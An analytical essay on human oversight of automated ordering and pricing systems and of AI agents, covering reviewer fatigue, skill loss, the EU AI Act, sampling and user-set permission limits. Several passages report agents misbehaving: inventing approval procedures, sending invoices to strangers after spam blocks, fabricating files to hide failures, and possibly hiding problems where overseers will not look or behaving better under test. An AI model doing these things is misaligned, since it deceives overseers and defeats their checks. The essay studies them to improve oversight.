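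Knowing about problems with agents doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review their actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, though knowing about problems may not be what causes the carelessness.

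### Reviewers who lose their skill

Bainbridge's central argument has the least direct support in the evidence from planning. Experienced vending-machine workers chose their overrides better than others did, so skill matters, and software gradually took over some buying decisions from Amazon's managers. Neither example shows that planners became worse at spotting bad orders after a company automated the good ones.

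Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and declining professional skills. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. But writing an essay is very different from approving a purchase order, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone would notice a wrong case size.

Sceptics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine judge its results, whereas people using an agent must authorise its actions while keeping track of a multi-step plan. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it.

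To counter fading skills, companies can also have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A supermarket could have its managers write their own orders one week in ten, before seeing the system's. Orders would be somewhat less accurate that week, but the company would also learn how often the managers' orders differ from the system's and which turn out to be right.

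Regular practice is a less useful remedy when agents are more capable, because the reviewer may never have learned the work. A manager who has ordered lasagnes for years can keep in practice. But if an agent drafts contracts under the laws of 12 countries, the buyer who approves them probably couldn't have written most of them, and a new employee who starts out supervising the agent may never learn to do the work at all. Lacking the skill from the start is a simpler problem than the loss of skill through disuse that Bainbridge described, but it is harder to fix.

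### Explanations that win approval

Most planning software presents a number without an argument for it, so the studies of planners show little about persuasion. Agents, however, can give a fluent reason for everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a confident style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do. Two of Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents described approval procedures that did not exist.

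Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, so training may favour smooth, oversimplified summaries even if nobody intends it, and those summaries make the next reviewer less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it in a deployed product.

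Withholding information from reviewers wouldn't help, because approval requests often already show the command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that someone who approves "python3 setup.py" has agreed to whatever the script contains. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to reject risky actions, but a diff does give a reviewer something to check.

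A diff also differs from an agent's explanation as evidence, because ordinary software produces it by comparing two files. If a buying agent reports that it has chosen the cheapest supplier, the reviewer needs to see the suppliers' original quotes rather than the agent's summary. This matters more as agents write better, because an agent could persuade a manager to accept an order for too many lasagnes, which a formula can't do.

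### Fewer errors, and harder ones

People tend to miss rare errors, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors a more accurate system makes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more harmless requests. The decline could reflect boredom as well as the rarity of dangerous commands, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

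The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 commands. The company doesn't compare the results this way, but its figures show that people stopped 137 of the 937 commands the check blocked (15 per cent) and only six of the 116 it missed (5 per cent). Using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The people in this experiment were a poor backup because they tended to miss the same commands as the software.

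A company can be better off with a more accurate system even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose an ordering system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes five errors in 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer, now bored, catches 15 per cent, so about four get through. Review now catches almost nothing, but the number of bad orders has fallen by almost 80 per cent.

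This reply holds only if the remaining errors are of similar size. In the example, the better system does more damage if each missed error costs about five times as much. That is unlikely when the product is lasagne, but quite possible with agents, because companies give more authority to systems that seldom fail. A company might let its old software order three cases of a product but let its new agent sign a five-year contract.

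### Where the comparison breaks down

Oversight is unusually easy to study in ordering and pricing, because a company makes thousands of similar decisions a week and soon learns what it sold. It can therefore test its managers' overrides by experiment. Few of an agent's more important decisions can be tested this way. There may be only one supplier contract or one reply to a regulator, and a month later nobody can say whether it was the best one available.

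Most ordering errors cost little and last only until the next delivery, so opt-out approval, where an order goes through unless someone objects, can make sense. The same default would be reckless for an agent that can publish customer records, because it can't retrieve them afterward.

An ordering formula also has no aims, so it makes the same mistake whether or not anyone is checking, and a test in March helps predict how it will behave in April. An agent pursues a goal and can look for ways around an obstacle. When email providers blocked one agent's spam, it started sending invoices to strangers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by making up files or substituting sources. They warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its problems to those areas. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, planted tasks will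 overstate how well they behave the rest of the time.

Agents are in some ways easier to oversee than forecasting software, which doesn't ask people about local changes such as a nearby college closing. The Decoder reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Models can also check other models' actions faster and more cheaply than any human reviewer. But an agent that decides when to ask also decides when people supervise it, and a checker built on the same model may share its weaknesses, as the AI manager of Anthropic's office shop did.

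These differences affect the findings from planning systems in opposite directions.

| Finding from planning systems | With more capable agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People's overrides often reduce profit | Weaker | It assumes an agreed measure and software that shares the company's goal |
| A company can learn which overrides to block | Weaker | It needs many similar decisions with known results |
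| Letting decisions through by default is often cheap | Weaker | Some actions can't be undone |
| Approval can come too late or cover the wrong number | Stronger | Agents make promises before they place an order |
| Limits widen without evidence | Stronger | Each extra permission covers more kinds of action |
| Records show an approval but not a review | Stronger | An agent may also write or misreport the record |

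The first row matters most for policy. Merchants at a car-parts retailer lowered profits by overriding a pricing tool, but that doesn't mean overruling an agent with the wrong goal would do harm. Even a clumsy refusal may be valuable when the agent's goal is wrong.

### What the law demands

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

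This duty doesn't cover ordinary stock, purchasing and pricing systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its use appears on a list. The list covers areas such as education, policing, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not ordering goods, choosing suppliers, or setting shop prices, hotel rates, air fares or rents.

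Some business tasks are on the list, including pricing life or health insurance for individuals, recruiting staff, and allocating work according to a person's behaviour. The agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm could therefore order 120 eggs without triggering the oversight duty, but hiring baristas probably would trigger it. If a company gives one agent several jobs, the law may require adequate oversight for only some of them.

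Even those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The EU's data protection law separately restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing, but that doesn't cover an order for tinned tomatoes. American accounting law doesn't seem to require a person to approve every purchase either.

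A law that requires a person to be present can also leave that person with nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system greyed out unsafe responses, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. Those with a single option made better decisions, because the AI had picked the right one, but they felt less responsible when the drone finally crashed. Participants with two or four options were no more accurate than those with six. The support improved decisions only when it left participants no choice, and their presence then added little except someone who could be held responsible.

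This fits Green's second complaint, that oversight rules give false reassurance. The casino hotels benefited in court from being free to refuse prices, though they may never have done so. But Green's first complaint is too sweeping for planning. People improved forecasts when they lowered them, and a reviewer stopped an agent's email to MIT. Those successes came in particular circumstances that a general requirement for a "human in the loop" doesn't identify.

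Green proposes that government agencies justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. Public approval would be unnecessary for software such as a supermarket's ordering system, but requiring evidence would suit companies too. For example, an airline that says its analysts oversee its fares could publish how many planted errors they catch.

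### From single approvals to limits and audits

If people can't examine every decision, companies could have them set limits in advance, check a sample and audit the results. Planning systems provide good evidence for this, including two cases where a company got more from people by using their judgement less often. Vending-machine workers did less damage when they had only two overrides per machine, and at Zalando a ranking of overrides identified many that lost money.

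Statistics can help to decide where to use it. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed number of human checks among many tasks when nobody knows in advance where the AI is unreliable. If the difficulty were known, each task should receive checks in proportion to

√(*w*·*A*/*c*)

where *w* is the task's importance, *A* is the variation in human answers that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained, and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose promotional orders have nine times the unexplained variation of ordinary ones, and the importance and cost are the same. Each promotional category should then get three times as many checks. The method estimates *A* as the results come in and moves later checks accordingly.

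In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of distributing human answers evenly while using up to 22.7 per cent fewer of them. On real data from a 68-question survey, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent. The method is designed to estimate averages accurately, so it can help detect that promotional forecasts run 10 per cent too high, but it is not useful for finding a single fraudulent order.

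Sampling in general has the same weakness. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, an audit of 300 random decisions has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, and it would find that decision only after the disaster had happened.

Setting limits in advance works, but people have to be willing to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

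| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model screens, person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Most participants set hardly any limits, so this is weaker evidence against limits than it seems. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent the decision back to themselves, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Where they chose "allow" or "never", the rules blocked 31 of 46 such actions, a higher rate than in any of the three groups overall. Participants chose those rules themselves, so this comparison is only suggestive. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the third group without randomising, which weakens the comparison between groups.

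A company is in a better position than these participants because it can have specialists write limits with specific amounts and test them on last year's orders. For a buying agent, "up to €500 per supplier per day, from approved suppliers, for contracts of no more than three months" is a better rule than "ask before spending money", because it settles most cases and leaves a few that deserve attention. But a wrong limit, like a wrong case size, causes the same mistake in every decision that relies on it.

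Audits need records and motivated auditors. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who read an AI assistant's conversations with students and commented on its mistakes. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but no change to the screen could remove their doubt about its effect. The lecturer had deliberately held back most of their feedback from the assistant. A company that files its audit reports without changing any settings would have the same problem.

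For stock orders and most prices, limits, random checks and planted errors are on balance the better form of oversight, because mistakes happen often enough to measure and the company can absorb the loss from each one. For actions that a company can't undo, a person still needs to approve each one beforehand. That person needs few enough requests to read them all, and evidence that the agent didn't write. Even Anthropic, which wants its users to stop approving routine commands, recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
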